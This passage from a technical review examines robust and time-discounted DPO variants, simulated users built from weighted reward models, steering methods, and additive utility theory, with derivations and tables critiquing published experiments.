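Distributionally robust training minimises the model's worst-case average loss over a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set. If the new users' choices follow a distribution in that set, the model's average loss on them can't exceed that worst case. This guarantee explains good results under new weights only if the distribution of the reweighted data is in the set and the practical algorithm stays close to the theory. None of the methods tested under new weights clearly meets both conditions, so their gains may have other causes.

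The published convergence theorems describe how quickly training approaches the best robust model as the data grows, not how well that model suits people with other weights. Xu and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models, that the error in the parameters of WDPO and KLDPO shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. For ordinary DPO the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data with the robust methods, compared with four times as much with DPO.

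### Giving more weight to badly predicted pairs

KLDPO's ambiguity set contains every distribution of prompts, answers and labels within a chosen KL divergence of the training distribution. The divergence is infinite if the new distribution includes something that had zero probability in the training distribution. When the higher-scoring answer is always labeled as preferred, the opposite label has zero probability, so a change of weights that flips any share of the labels is outside the set, however large the chosen divergence.

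With sampled labels, both outcomes are possible for every pair, so a large enough set does contain the change. For the two answers about cleaning products, moving the weight on helpfulness from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the probability that A gets the label from 73% to 38%, a divergence of 0.27. In the emotion test, moving the weight on anger from 0.1 to 0.9 would give an average divergence of only about 0.03 if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and are uncorrelated, because labels sampled from such small score gaps are mostly noise under either set of weights.

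The algorithm is more limited than the theory because it can only reweight the training sample, in which each pair of answers normally appears once, with one label. KLDPO multiplies the influence of each pair by a factor proportional to $\exp(\ell/\tau)$, where $\ell$ is the pair's loss and $\tau$ is a temperature. This changes how much a pair counts, but it can't create the opposite label.

If the labels are sampled, some pairs already have a label that goes against the mixture reward, and KLDPO can give these more weight. The effect is easiest to see in an ideal case with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit every pair separately. Let $m$ be the model's margin, $s_\theta(y_1) - s_\theta(y_2)$, and let $d$ be the reward gap under the training weights. The loss is higher by exactly $m$ when the label goes against the model's preference, so those cases count $\exp(m/\tau)$ times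 as much. Setting the derivative of the average of $\exp(\ell/\tau)$ to zero gives

$$m = \frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\, d .$$

In this ideal case, ordinary DPO would reach $m = d$. KLDPO shrinks every margin by the same factor and leaves the order of the answers unchanged. It has the same optimum as ordinary DPO with $\beta$ multiplied by $(1+\tau)/\tau$, which is a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model. This doubles $\beta$ at $\tau = 1$ and multiplies it by 11 at $\tau = 0.1$.

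In practice, training stops well short of that optimum, and reweighting can have a different effect before that point. For their larger Llama models, Xu and colleagues used $\tau$ as low as 0.005, with $\beta = 0.01$. Early in training, if the log-probability ratio between the two answers is 10 lower for one pair than for another, the first pair gets about 22,000 times as much weight. A few pairs can then supply nearly all of a batch's gradient.

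The robust DPO of Mandal and colleagues also reweights existing pairs. Its ambiguity set uses total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a change of weights flips 34% of deterministic labels, the distance is 0.34. A set with a radius of 0.4 would contain the new distribution, although the method is meant for changes in the prompts.

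In practice, the method looks for the worst case among the pairs in each minibatch. It keeps every pair's label but moves weight from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. In a batch of ten with a radius of 0.2, the two lowest-loss pairs drop out and the highest-loss pair counts three times. At a radius of 1, only the highest-loss pair counts.

### Making the model less sensitive to the text

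The Wasserstein distance in WDPO measures how much probability has to move and how far. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when probability moves to an outcome that was impossible before. The theoretical set can therefore include flipped labels if the radius is large enough and the chosen distance between a pair and its relabelled copy is finite.

The practical algorithm replaces this set with the penalty on sharp changes in the loss:

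$$\ell + \rho_o \,\lVert \nabla_z \ell \rVert^2 .$$

$z$ stands for the text's embeddings, the vectors that represent its words inside the model, and $\rho_o$ sets the strength of the penalty. Labels have no continuous substitute like embeddings, so they stay fixed.

The theorem behind this approximation also assumes a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is on the order of 0.01 for 10,000 pairs. Changing the weights flips the same share of labels no matter how many pairs the experimenter collects. The penalty therefore protects against small changes in the texts when the labels stay the same, but not against many flipped labels.

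WDPO might still help under new weights if it stops the model from relying on a few words that the training reward happens to favour, though this is a guess. The formula does imply that WDPO doesn't limit margins the way KLDPO does in the ideal case. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the margin multiplied by $-\sigma(-m)$, so WDPO's penalty on the loss gradient fades as the model becomes more confident in the labelled answer.

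### Allowing labels to flip

TPO does allow for flipped labels. Its preference term considers each pair separately and lets up to a share $\rho$ of the probability move to the opposite label. If a share $\varepsilon$ moves, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(m) + \varepsilon\,\varphi(-m), \qquad \varphi(m) = \ln(1+e^{-m}).$$

Since $\varphi(-m) - \varphi(m) = m$, this equals $\varphi(m) + \varepsilon m$. When the margin is positive, the worst case is the largest allowed share, $\varepsilon = \rho$. When it is negative, the worst case is no flipping at all. The robust loss is therefore

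$$\varphi(m) + \rho \max(m, 0).$$

For $\rho$ between 0 and 0.5, the derivative is zero where $1/(1+e^m) = \rho$, which gives a target margin of

$$m^* = \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

The target margin is 1.39 at $\rho = 0.2$ and 4.6 at $\rho = 0.01$, whereas ordinary DPO has no finite target here. Jian and Yang used $\beta = 0.1$, so even reaching the lower target means that training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about a million.

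This set allows flips, but it doesn't contain the change of weights in the experiment. There, the higher-scoring answer is always labeled as preferred, so any pair that flips does so completely, which requires $\rho = 1$ for that pair. The target margin is already zero at $\rho = 0.5$, so a radius large enough to include the change would stop the model from learning any preference.

The term also treats all pairs alike, but a change of weights flips only contested pairs, mostly those with small gaps. If the gaps are Gaussian and uncorrelated and the weight moves from 0.2 to 0.8, a pair whose mixed gap is half a standard deviation has a 39% chance of flipping, compared with 14% for a gap of two standard deviations. If the model's margins roughly follow the reward gaps, the cap restrains the model most on the pairs whose labels are least likely to flip.

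One of Jian and Yang's other tests suits the preference term better. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels, switched off TPO's other two terms, and tested the models on clean labels. When they flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps, TPO beat all the other methods at the higher flip rates. Limiting confidence makes sense in that test because the pairs that look clearest are the mislabeled ones, whereas a change of weights mostly flips pairs with small reward gaps.

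*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* presents DPO-PRO, which adjusts its caution to each pair. It starts from an estimated probability $q$ that people prefer the first answer and allows any probability $p$ for which

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho .$$

For the cleaning products, $q$ is 0.73 under the old weights and the new probability is 0.38, so the set includes the change only if $\rho$ is at least 0.64. The largest $\rho$ in the paper's experiments is 0.1. At that $\rho$, the worst-case probability for A is 0.59, and the target margin falls from 1.0 to 0.37. The target margin is zero at that $\rho$ for any pair with a reward gap below 0.62.

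This is closer to what a change of weights requires. Contested pairs tend to have small mixed gaps because their two component gaps partly cancel, so DPO-PRO trains more cautiously on the pairs that are more likely to flip. But it still treats a contested pair the same as a unanimous pair with an equally small gap. It also needs $q$ itself, because with only one yes-or-no label per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1, the set shrinks to a single point, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. In a gold-reward experiment, $q$ is easy to calculate from the scores, but the paper tests only randomly flipped labels.

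### Other reasons a robust method might win

All of these methods learn from answers and labels, or from label probabilities, without seeing the component rewards. If the training labels depend on fear alone, the data are the same whether future users will care about anger or joy, so no method could use them to prepare for anger but not joy. Giving anger a weight of 0.1 in the labels adds only slightly more information. If a robust model still does better as the weight shifts towards anger, a general effect of training is a plausible explanation.

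**Regularisation** is one such effect. It discourages a model from fitting accidental features of its training data, which can improve its answers to new prompts under any weights. TPO's preference term is closely related to label smoothing, a common regulariser that treats each label as wrong with a small fixed probability. The two losses are identical whenever the margin is positive.

A robust model may also have **moved less from the reference model**, which can look like robustness, just as early stopping can. Xu and colleagues describe early stopping as the way to get the best robustness from ordinary DPO. The noise experiments with DPO-PRO show how learning less can help. With 60% of the preferences flipped, the training labels are wrong more often than right, so a model does better if it doesn't learn from them. At that noise level, the most cautious version of DPO-PRO had the highest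 win rate according to the reward model, 24.1% against 21.8% for DPO. Without noise it had the lowest, 27.2% against 29.8% for DPO. With 30% flipped, all three versions of DPO-PRO did worse than DPO on this measure, despite the paper's claim of an advantage at every noise level.

Finally, the robust method may have been **better at optimising the original objective**. Mandal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested it on held-out data from its training dataset and on two unfamiliar datasets. On the held-out data, ordinary DPO scored 60.9, and the robust version reached 64.5 at a radius of 1, where only the worst pair in each batch counts. That 3.6-point gain is larger than the best gains on the unfamiliar datasets, 1.4 and 3.3 points. Protection against unfamiliar data can't explain an improvement on familiar data, but concentrating on badly predicted pairs may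 have trained the model faster.

The same problem affects comparisons under changed weights. Under convex mixing, let $A$ and $B$ be a robust method's gains over DPO on the two components. Its gain at any weight $\alpha$ is

$$\alpha A + (1-\alpha) B = \underbrace{\alpha_0 A + (1-\alpha_0) B}_{\text{gain at the training weights}} + (\alpha - \alpha_0)(A - B).$$

Only the last term depends on the change in weights. If a method gains 0.05 on one component and 0.03 on the other after training at equal weights, it is ahead by 0.04 before the weights change. Moving all the weight to the first component adds only 0.01 to that lead. Xu and colleagues' robust models trained on correctness and helpfulness were also ahead before the weights changed, and robustness to new weights can't explain that lead.

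### What TPO's separate terms suggest

The best available evidence on these explanations comes from Jian and Yang's tests of TPO with only one of its protections switched on. The prompt term shifts the prompt's embeddings slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the model on the altered prompt. It doesn't change the answers or labels, and the test with new weights uses unaltered prompts. Yet under the new weights on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the prompt term alone improved on DPO by far more than the preference term alone did.

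Each term helped more against the change that the other was designed for. The prompt term added 1.52 points when the prompts changed, less than it added when the weights changed. The preference term added 1.13 points when the prompts changed, about three times its gain under new weights. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that each term protects against its own kind of shift.

The published accuracies allow a further check if both tests use the same pairs of answers and only the labels differ. Agreeing with the new label on a pair whose label flipped means disagreeing with the old one, so averaging a method's gains over DPO under the old and new weights cancels out the flipped pairs and leaves its gain on the pairs that kept their labels. The rest of its gain under the new weights comes from the flipped pairs. The table's figures are in percentage points.

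| Base model and method | Gain over DPO, old weights | Gain over DPO, new weights | Part from unflipped pairs | Part from flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-0.5B** | | | | |
| TPO, prompt term only | −0.94 | +2.09 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| TPO, preference term only | −1.23 | +0.35 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| WDPO | −2.00 | +1.08 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| TPO | +0.08 | +2.51 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | | |
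| TPO, prompt term only | +1.03 | +0.39 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| TPO, preference term only | +1.00 | +0.49 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| WDPO | −1.22 | −1.63 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| TPO | +1.82 | +1.34 | +1.6 | −0.2 |

On Qwen, WDPO and the preference term gained on flipped pairs and lost on unflipped pairs. A model that had learned the old preferences less thoroughly would do the same. The prompt term and full TPO gained on both kinds of pair, so learning less can't fully explain their gains. About half of TPO's advantage came from pairs whose labels never changed.

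On Llama, no method gained on the flipped pairs. The versions of TPO beat DPO because they were more accurate on pairs that people with the old and new weights would judge the same way, which suggests that the improvement came from regularisation or better optimisation. With only three runs per method, the smaller figures in the last two columns could easily be due to chance, but the contrast between the two base models is fairly clear.

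Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so a cap that shrinks a margin from 5 to 1.39 doesn't directly change the accuracy. The preference term can affect accuracy only by changing what else the model learns, which may be why it helped so little under the new weights. It might help more in a test that scores the answers a model writes, where the size of the margins matters.

### How to separate the explanations

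An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving DPO as many tuning trials as the other methods and comparing all the methods at equal KL distance from the reference model. If the robust methods' lead disappeared, differences in optimisation or in movement away from the reference model would be enough to explain that lead.

Placebo versions of the robust methods would test whether their worst-case calculations matter:

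- For KLDPO, the experimenter could calculate the usual weights in each batch and then shuffle them among the pairs. The gradient would still come from a few pairs, but no longer from those with the highest losses.
- For TPO's prompt term, random changes to the embeddings could replace the harmful ones, at the same size. If these helped just as much, the benefit would come from ordinary regularisation.

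The experimenter should also report accuracy separately for unanimous pairs, contested pairs that keep their labels, and contested pairs whose labels flip. If robust training protects against new weights, the accuracy gain should be mainly on the flipped pairs and should grow as more labels flip. An equal gain on unanimous pairs would suggest better training in general.

Another useful comparison would be a method that has access to the component scores and trains on labels from many weights. It would flip only the labels of contested pairs, so its score would show how much targeted protection can achieve. If KLDPO, WDPO and TPO scored far below it, that would suggest their ambiguity sets are a poor match for changes in weights. The emotion test is small enough that all of these comparisons would take little compute.

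## How are drift over time and differences between users simulated?

The experiments described so far gave every simulated annotator the same weights and changed them once, after training. Gold reward models can also simulate preferences that change while developers are still collecting data, or users whose preferences differ from one another. Both set-ups provide some comparisons from people who hold the new preferences, which WDPO, KLDPO and TPO never receive.

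### Discounting old labels

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, use a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward depends on the time $t$ when the annotator made the comparison:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_2,t)\big)$$

Under this model, a dataset can contain opposite labels for similar pairs, each of them correct when the annotator gave it. Ordinary DPO treats the disagreement as noise and learns whichever preference is more common. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) gives recent pairs more influence:

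$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \ln \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_{w,i}) - s_\theta(y_{l,i})\big)$$

Here $T$ is the present and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast old labels lose influence. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the newest pairs count fully, pairs 14 steps older count about half as much, and pairs 99 steps older count less than 1% as much.

Suppose the training pairs are spread evenly over 100 steps and preferences change at one of them. The table shows the share of the total weight on labels that reflect the new preferences.

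| Change at step | Ordinary DPO | NS-DPO, $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

After a late change, ordinary DPO learns mostly from outdated labels, while NS-DPO learns mostly from current ones. But discounting older labels reduces precision. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the weighted average over 100 steps is only about as precise as an unweighted average over 39 of them. Even so, NS-DPO matched DPO when Son and colleagues tested it on data without drift.

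The right discount depends on how much preferences have changed, which a developer usually doesn't know. For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall when $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B/(dT)}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $B$ is an upper limit on how far the best parameters move in total. The bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ as the number of pairs $n$ grows. In a small synthetic test with eight parameters, the final accuracy was about the same for any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.9, though lower values needed more training steps.

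NS-DPO gives older labels less weight so that a model fits current preferences, but it doesn't prepare the model for future ones. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, all the training labels came from the old weights, so discounting the older labels would only have thrown away data. The method helps once some people with the new preferences have labelled pairs and the developer has kept the dates. *WASP* (2026) gives some support for favouring recent data, since it found that in real histories of product reviews and paper abstracts, a user's latest entries predicted their next ones best.

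### Labels that switch partway through

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on three datasets with built-in drift. For the first, they assigned 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers, to random time steps. They used one reward model, PairRM, to label the pairs before a change point and another, ArmoRM, to label the later pairs and the 500 test pairs. They also set the share of pairs on which the two models disagreed, at values from 50% to 100%. This fixes the share of labels that flip, which is missing from the other studies.

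The second dataset is closer to the usual weighted mixture. It uses prompts and answers from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dialogues, and two of ArmoRM's 19 scores, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In the sudden version, the helpfulness score decides every label before the change point and the safety score decides every label after it. In the gradual version, helpfulness decides alone until step 33, the weight then moves steadily to safety, and safety decides alone from step 66. (The published formula has the two middle weights the wrong way round. Taken literally, it would jump to safety at step 33, drift back to helpfulness and jump to safety again at step 66.)

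When the change came late and reversed most of the labels, NS-DPO's accuracy on the test pairs was up to 20 points higher than that of the methods that ignore time. When the change was gradual, NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points.

The sudden changes were very large, reversing 70%, 80% or 90% of the labels on the helpful-harmless data. Under the earlier Gaussian estimate, a complete switch from one component to the other would reverse 70% of labels only if the components correlated at −0.59, and 90% only if they correlated at −0.95. But Son and colleagues found that helpfulness and safety labels were among the more correlated ones, so they must have selected pairs on which the two scores disagreed. They report that NS-DPO's advantage over DPO disappears when 70% or fewer of the labels change, although on the helpful-harmless data it was still ahead at 70% when the change came late.

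NS-DPO also had some help on this dataset, because the experimenters used the change point, $t_{\text{cp}}$, to set $\gamma$. Their formula, $\gamma = 1 - \ln(100)/(100 - t_{\text{cp}})$, gives labels from before the change at most about 1% of full weight. A developer could only use it after working out when preferences had changed. On the other two datasets, $\gamma$ was always 0.95.

The third dataset uses no reward model. Its questions about global issues come from GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered them. The answer probabilities shift step by step from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. At the final step, NS-DPO reached more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for DPO and another method that ignores time. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference. Although the answers come from people, the change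 over time is simulated using differences between countries.

Changing answer probabilities also simulates a different kind of shift from changing the weight on a criterion. Halfway between the American and Brazilian probabilities, the labels describe a population in which half the respondents answer like Americans and half like Brazilians. Suppose half of a population judges the two answers about cleaning products only by helpfulness and the other half only by harmlessness. If everyone always picks the higher-scoring answer, the labels split evenly. But if each person gave both criteria equal weight, everyone would choose answer A.

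### Replacing a reward model or moving a weight

Switching from PairRM to ArmoRM is mathematically a change in PairRM's weight from 1 to 0 in a mixture of the two models, but it doesn't necessarily represent a change in anyone's priorities. When weight moves from helpfulness to safety, a label flips because ArmoRM rates one answer as more helpful and the other as safer. When one general-purpose reward model replaces another, a label can also flip because PairRM scored a factual point incorrectly and ArmoRM scored it correctly, or because one of them gives long answers lower scores. A 60% weight on PairRM is also harder to interpret as a person's preferences than a 60% weight on helpfulness.

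The UltraFeedback experiment is a good test of whether a method can forget outdated labels, whatever made them outdated, but it is less informative about how people change their minds. The helpful-harmless data reflect such changes more closely, though both scores come from the same network and may share its errors.

Other researchers simulate drift by turning a user's reward upside down. *PEARL* (2026) replaces the reward $r$ of some users with $r_{\max} + r_{\min} - r$, so that their favourite option becomes their least favourite. In the gradual version, a share $a$ of the weight moves to the inverted reward, which gives

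$$(1-a)\,r + a\,(r_{\max} + r_{\min} - r) = (1-2a)\,r + \text{constant}.$$

Under inversion, the user's ranking stays the same until $a$ reaches one half, when every option is worth the same, and then reverses completely. When the weight on helpfulness changes instead, each pair of options that the reward models rank differently flips at its own threshold, and pairs they rank the same way never flip. Handling inversion is therefore a different test from handling a changing weight. *PREFER* (2026), which studies personalised summaries of product reviews, changes a weight so that the simulated user's interest shifts steadily from one aspect of a product to another. Its two learning methods followed the shift with a delay because they got feedback only after each summary.

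### A thousand users from ten reward models

Researchers simulate differences between users by drawing a separate set of weights for each user. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and eight answers to each from strong language models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Ten reward models scored every answer. A simulated user is a list of ten weights, and the user's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its ten scores.

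The weights come from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which produces random non-negative numbers that add up to one. Its concentration, $\kappa$, sets how evenly each user spreads the weight. A large $\kappa$ gives all ten models about the same weight for every user, so the users are alike, while a tiny $\kappa$ puts nearly all of each user's weight on one model. If a user splits their weight equally among $k$ models, the squared weights add up to $1/k$. The expected sum under the Dirichlet distribution is $(\kappa+1)/(10\kappa+1)$, so a typical user relies on about $(10\kappa+1)/(\kappa+1)$ models.

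Later studies reuse the benchmark with other values of $\kappa$. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) created 2,000 users at each of three values, and *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) drew five users.

| Concentration $\kappa$ | Models a typical user relies on | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0 | Bose and colleagues, "very diverse" |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | Zollo and colleagues; Bose and colleagues, "moderately diverse" |
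| 0.05 | 1.4 | Zollo and colleagues, main experiments |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | Zollo and colleagues; Bose and colleagues, "near uniform" |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* |

Even the "near uniform" users rely on fewer than two of the ten models. At 0.001, a population of 1,000 is effectively ten kinds of user, with about 100 copies of each.

Zollo and colleagues compared their weighted users with *persona prompting*, in which a model judges answers on behalf of a described person, such as someone of a given age and profession. They gave 500 such descriptions to one reward model. A majority of the personas chose the same answer on close to 90% of prompts, while a majority of the weighted users did so on only about half. At least five of the eight answers were somebody's favourite on about 60% of prompts with the weighted users, compared with 30% with the personas. This second comparison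 slightly favours the weighted users, because there were 1,000 of them and only 500 personas. The weighted users' disagreements also looked sensible in one respect, since they disagreed more about prompts with words such as "poem" or "opinion" than about prompts that began with "who" or "when".

The variety in simulated preferences depends heavily on which answers a study compares. Bose and colleagues paired each user's highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Even at the "very diverse" setting, a single reward model trained on everyone's choices picked the right answer for 86.4% of new pairs from new users. The ten reward models' scores evidently agree much more on which answers are bad than on which one is best.

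Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users with real people using OpinionQA, a set of opinion survey questions with known answers from the US public. They measured how closely the distribution of simulated answers matched the real one on each question, where 1 is a perfect match. The simulated population scored 0.839, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study, and it matched 59 of 60 demographic groups more closely than those models did.

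This result is encouraging, but it only tests the simulated population as a whole, not the individual users. A simulated population could match the share of Americans who worry about hiring by computer and the share who think men and women have similar interests, while its users combine these opinions in ways that few people do. The older language models were also a weak baseline, since a single model tends to give much the same answer every time. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users depict human behaviour faithfully, and offer them as a challenging setting for developing methods.

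*PersonalLLM* computes a weighted sum of the reward models' raw scores, so models with widely spread scores count for more. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) used the same ten models but first scaled each one's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. *PersonalLLM* also has no negative weights, so if all ten models prefer one answer, every user does too. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) removes that limit. Its users either like or dislike each of 13 features, such as length or the number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible kinds of user, each with an exact opposite.

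### Learning a new user's weights

Bose and colleagues learn a small set of shared reward functions from many users' choices, then keep those functions fixed and fit only the weights for each new simulated user, which can take just a few comparisons. With nine comparisons per new user at the "very diverse" setting, this method predicted 93.3% of the user's other choices, compared with 86.4% for a single model shared by all users. At the "near uniform" setting, the gain was smaller, from 93.1% to 96.1%.

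Nine comparisons are enough partly because the method only has to identify which of ten kinds of user it has, and because the simulated users never make mistakes. With real annotators, the same method predicted between 66% and 71% of new users' choices.

Reward models predict the choices of users with unusual weights less accurately. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained several reward models on the choices of *PersonalLLM* users. An ordinary reward model was right 87.9% of the time for users with common preferences and 56.7% for those with rare ones. One method designed for personalisation was right only 34.0% of the time for the rare group, which is worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues raised accuracy for this group to 75.0% by training a specialist model for each group and then training a single model to imitate the specialists.

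### Robust, up-to-date or steerable

*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes how a developer who knows a user's weights can *steer* a model, adapting it to those weights at the time of use without retraining. Robust training, discounting and steering require different information.

| Response | Needed for training | Needed at the time of use |
|---|---|---|
| One robust model (WDPO, KLDPO, TPO) | Labelled pairs and a guess at how large a change to guard against | Nothing |
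| Discounting old data (NS-DPO) | Dated pairs, some of them from after the change, and a discount rate | Nothing, but each further change requires new labels and retraining |
| Steering | A separate reward for each criterion | The user's weights |

In the earlier example of three models, B was the safest choice for somebody who didn't know the future weights. Its regret was 0.12 at a weight of 0.8 on anger, so somebody who knew that weight in advance could have chosen a model that scored 0.12 higher.

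*Rewarded Soups*, one of the three main ways to steer a model, trains one model for each criterion and averages their parameters in the proportions the user wants. *Bone Soups* is a variant that trains each starting model on an unequal mixture of the criteria instead of a single one. In practice, the average of two networks often behaves like a compromise between them, but this isn't guaranteed.

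Shi and colleagues' decoding method instead mixes the models' output probabilities, which has a firmer theoretical basis but requires running every model for each token.

In *weight-conditioned training*, a single model is given the weights in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and its answer is rewarded according to those weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* uses this approach in its adversarial method, MAESTRO. The paper compares MAESTRO with both kinds of soup and with two other single-model methods: RiC, which writes target scores into the prompt, and Panacea, which feeds the weights into small add-on modules. All the methods started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The results below are for harmlessness and helpfulness, at eleven weights from 0 to 1.

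| Method | Training time (GPU hours) | Average score | Score at the worst-served weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| RiC | 20.1 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 1.32 | 0.76 |

Training a separate model for each of the eleven weights took 102 GPU hours, and MAESTRO matched or beat those models too. They were meant to be oracle policies, but they clearly fell short of the best attainable scores. MAESTRO also stayed ahead when different reward models scored the same answers, while RiC's results collapsed. But in a test on summaries, Bone Soups scored better than MAESTRO at the worst-served weight.

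### Steering at weights the model never saw

The soups are the clearest test of new reward weights, because their starting models are trained at only two settings and every mixture in between is new. In these results, averaging parameters works, but considerably less well than training on the intermediate weights.

In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a weight-conditioned model at weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then tested it on four random sets of weights not used in training. They found no obvious loss of quality, and the model's scores still followed the requested weights. But with two criteria, any weight between 0 and 1 is within 0.05 of one used in training. As He and colleagues point out, the test covers only interpolation, since training included both extremes. Leaving weights above, say, 0.7 out of training would have made the test much harder.

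The choice of training weights can greatly affect how well a model can be steered between preferences. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, a model trained mostly on nearly equal weights could be steered well between harmlessness and helpfulness, but barely at all between humour and helpfulness. Training with more extreme weights restored the steering range between humour and helpfulness. In MAESTRO, the adversary chooses the weights.

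The same paper also changed the criteria by giving a model trained on one of these two pairs instructions for the other. The model's scores spanned a range four to five times as wide as the original Llama model's with the same instructions. Both pairs include helpfulness, so only one of the two criteria was new.

Steering with DPO is harder, because only contested pairs get different labels under different weights. If a model rarely writes such pairs, it gets nearly the same labels whatever weights are in its prompt. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports this problem with an earlier weight-conditioned version of DPO, which hardly responded to the weights when the researchers rebuilt it on Llama 2. The original work, which used a larger model and longer training, did get a wide range of behavior.

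All of these tests give the model the correct weights. Users can't be expected to know their exact weights, so a working system would have to estimate them from users' choices, as Bose and colleagues do, and pass them to a steering method. By the earlier Gaussian estimate for uncorrelated components, mistaking a weight of 0.4 for 0.6 would lose little of the attainable gain, but mistaking 0.2 for 0.8 would lose more than half. Users with rare preferences are most at risk of such large errors.

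## Can a set of weights describe what people care about?

Simulating a user with weights, or steering a model by them, assumes that the user has weights. For one person at one time, this means some fixed $\alpha$ makes the mixture reward rank answers as that person would. Economists worked out decades ago the conditions under which such a sum can represent a person's preferences, and decision researchers have since tested whether the weights people state have the meaning that the sum requires.

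### When criteria add up

Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, studied preferences that a sum can represent, with one term for each criterion:

$$V(y) = v_1\big(r_1(y)\big) + v_2\big(r_2(y)\big) + \dots + v_k\big(r_k(y)\big)$$

Each function $v_i$ converts a score on one criterion into value for the person. The main requirement is *preferential independence*. For any group of criteria, the person's ranking of answers that differ only on that group must not depend on the scores those answers share on the remaining criteria.

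Most readers would like a correct answer to sound confident and a wrong one to sound hesitant. A weighted sum of separate scores for correctness and confidence can't represent this preference, because confidence would need a higher value than hesitation when the answer is correct and a lower value when it is wrong. An experimenter could avoid the problem by replacing confidence with another criterion, such as how well an answer's confidence matches its correctness.

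If at least three criteria matter to the person, independence is enough for a sum to describe their preferences, given some technical assumptions such as continuity. With only two, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, anyone who always wants more of both satisfies independence. A sum then also requires the trade-offs to add up, which is called the *Thomsen condition*. For example, suppose that raising helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.4 exactly makes up for a fall in harmlessness from 0.6 to 0.5, and that raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 exactly makes up for a fall from 0.7 to 0.6. Then raising helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.6 must exactly make up for a fall in harmlessness from 0.7 to 0.5.

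The proofs also assume that some criteria vary finely enough that a change in one can exactly offset a change in another. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that at least three criteria must have this property if independence is the only other assumption, and at least two if the Thomsen condition also holds.

The mixture reward $r_\alpha$ requires stronger assumptions than these. It uses the reward models' scores directly, so each $v_i$ has to be linear. A rise in harmlessness from 0.1 to 0.2 must be worth exactly as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. Geometric mixing replaces the linear functions with logarithms, which is just as specific an assumption. Someone's preferences could be additive in Debreu's sense and still not fit any $\alpha$.

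Linear utility is popular partly because it is manageable. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, call it the canonical model for preferences over several attributes, citing Keeney and Raiffa's textbook among others. They also prove that if we drop linearity and assume only that two people never object to more of anything, finding the outcome that is best for them jointly can take an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

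### What people mean by a weight

In a weighted sum, the weights act as exchange rates between criteria. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* states that weights must be proportional to the relative value of a one-unit change in each criterion, so if the units change, the weights have to change too. Decision analysts often score the worst available option 0 and the best 10 on each criterion. When the options are nearly the same price, ten points of price represent very little money, so price should get a small weight.

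People adjust their weights much less than this. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviews the experiments using an index that is 1 when people adjust fully for the range and 0 when they don't adjust at all. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found values from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. The index depends on how people are asked for their weights. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995), it was only 0.12 when participants rated importance directly, 0.62 when they judged the value of going from the worst to the best level of each criterion ("swing weights"), and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs.

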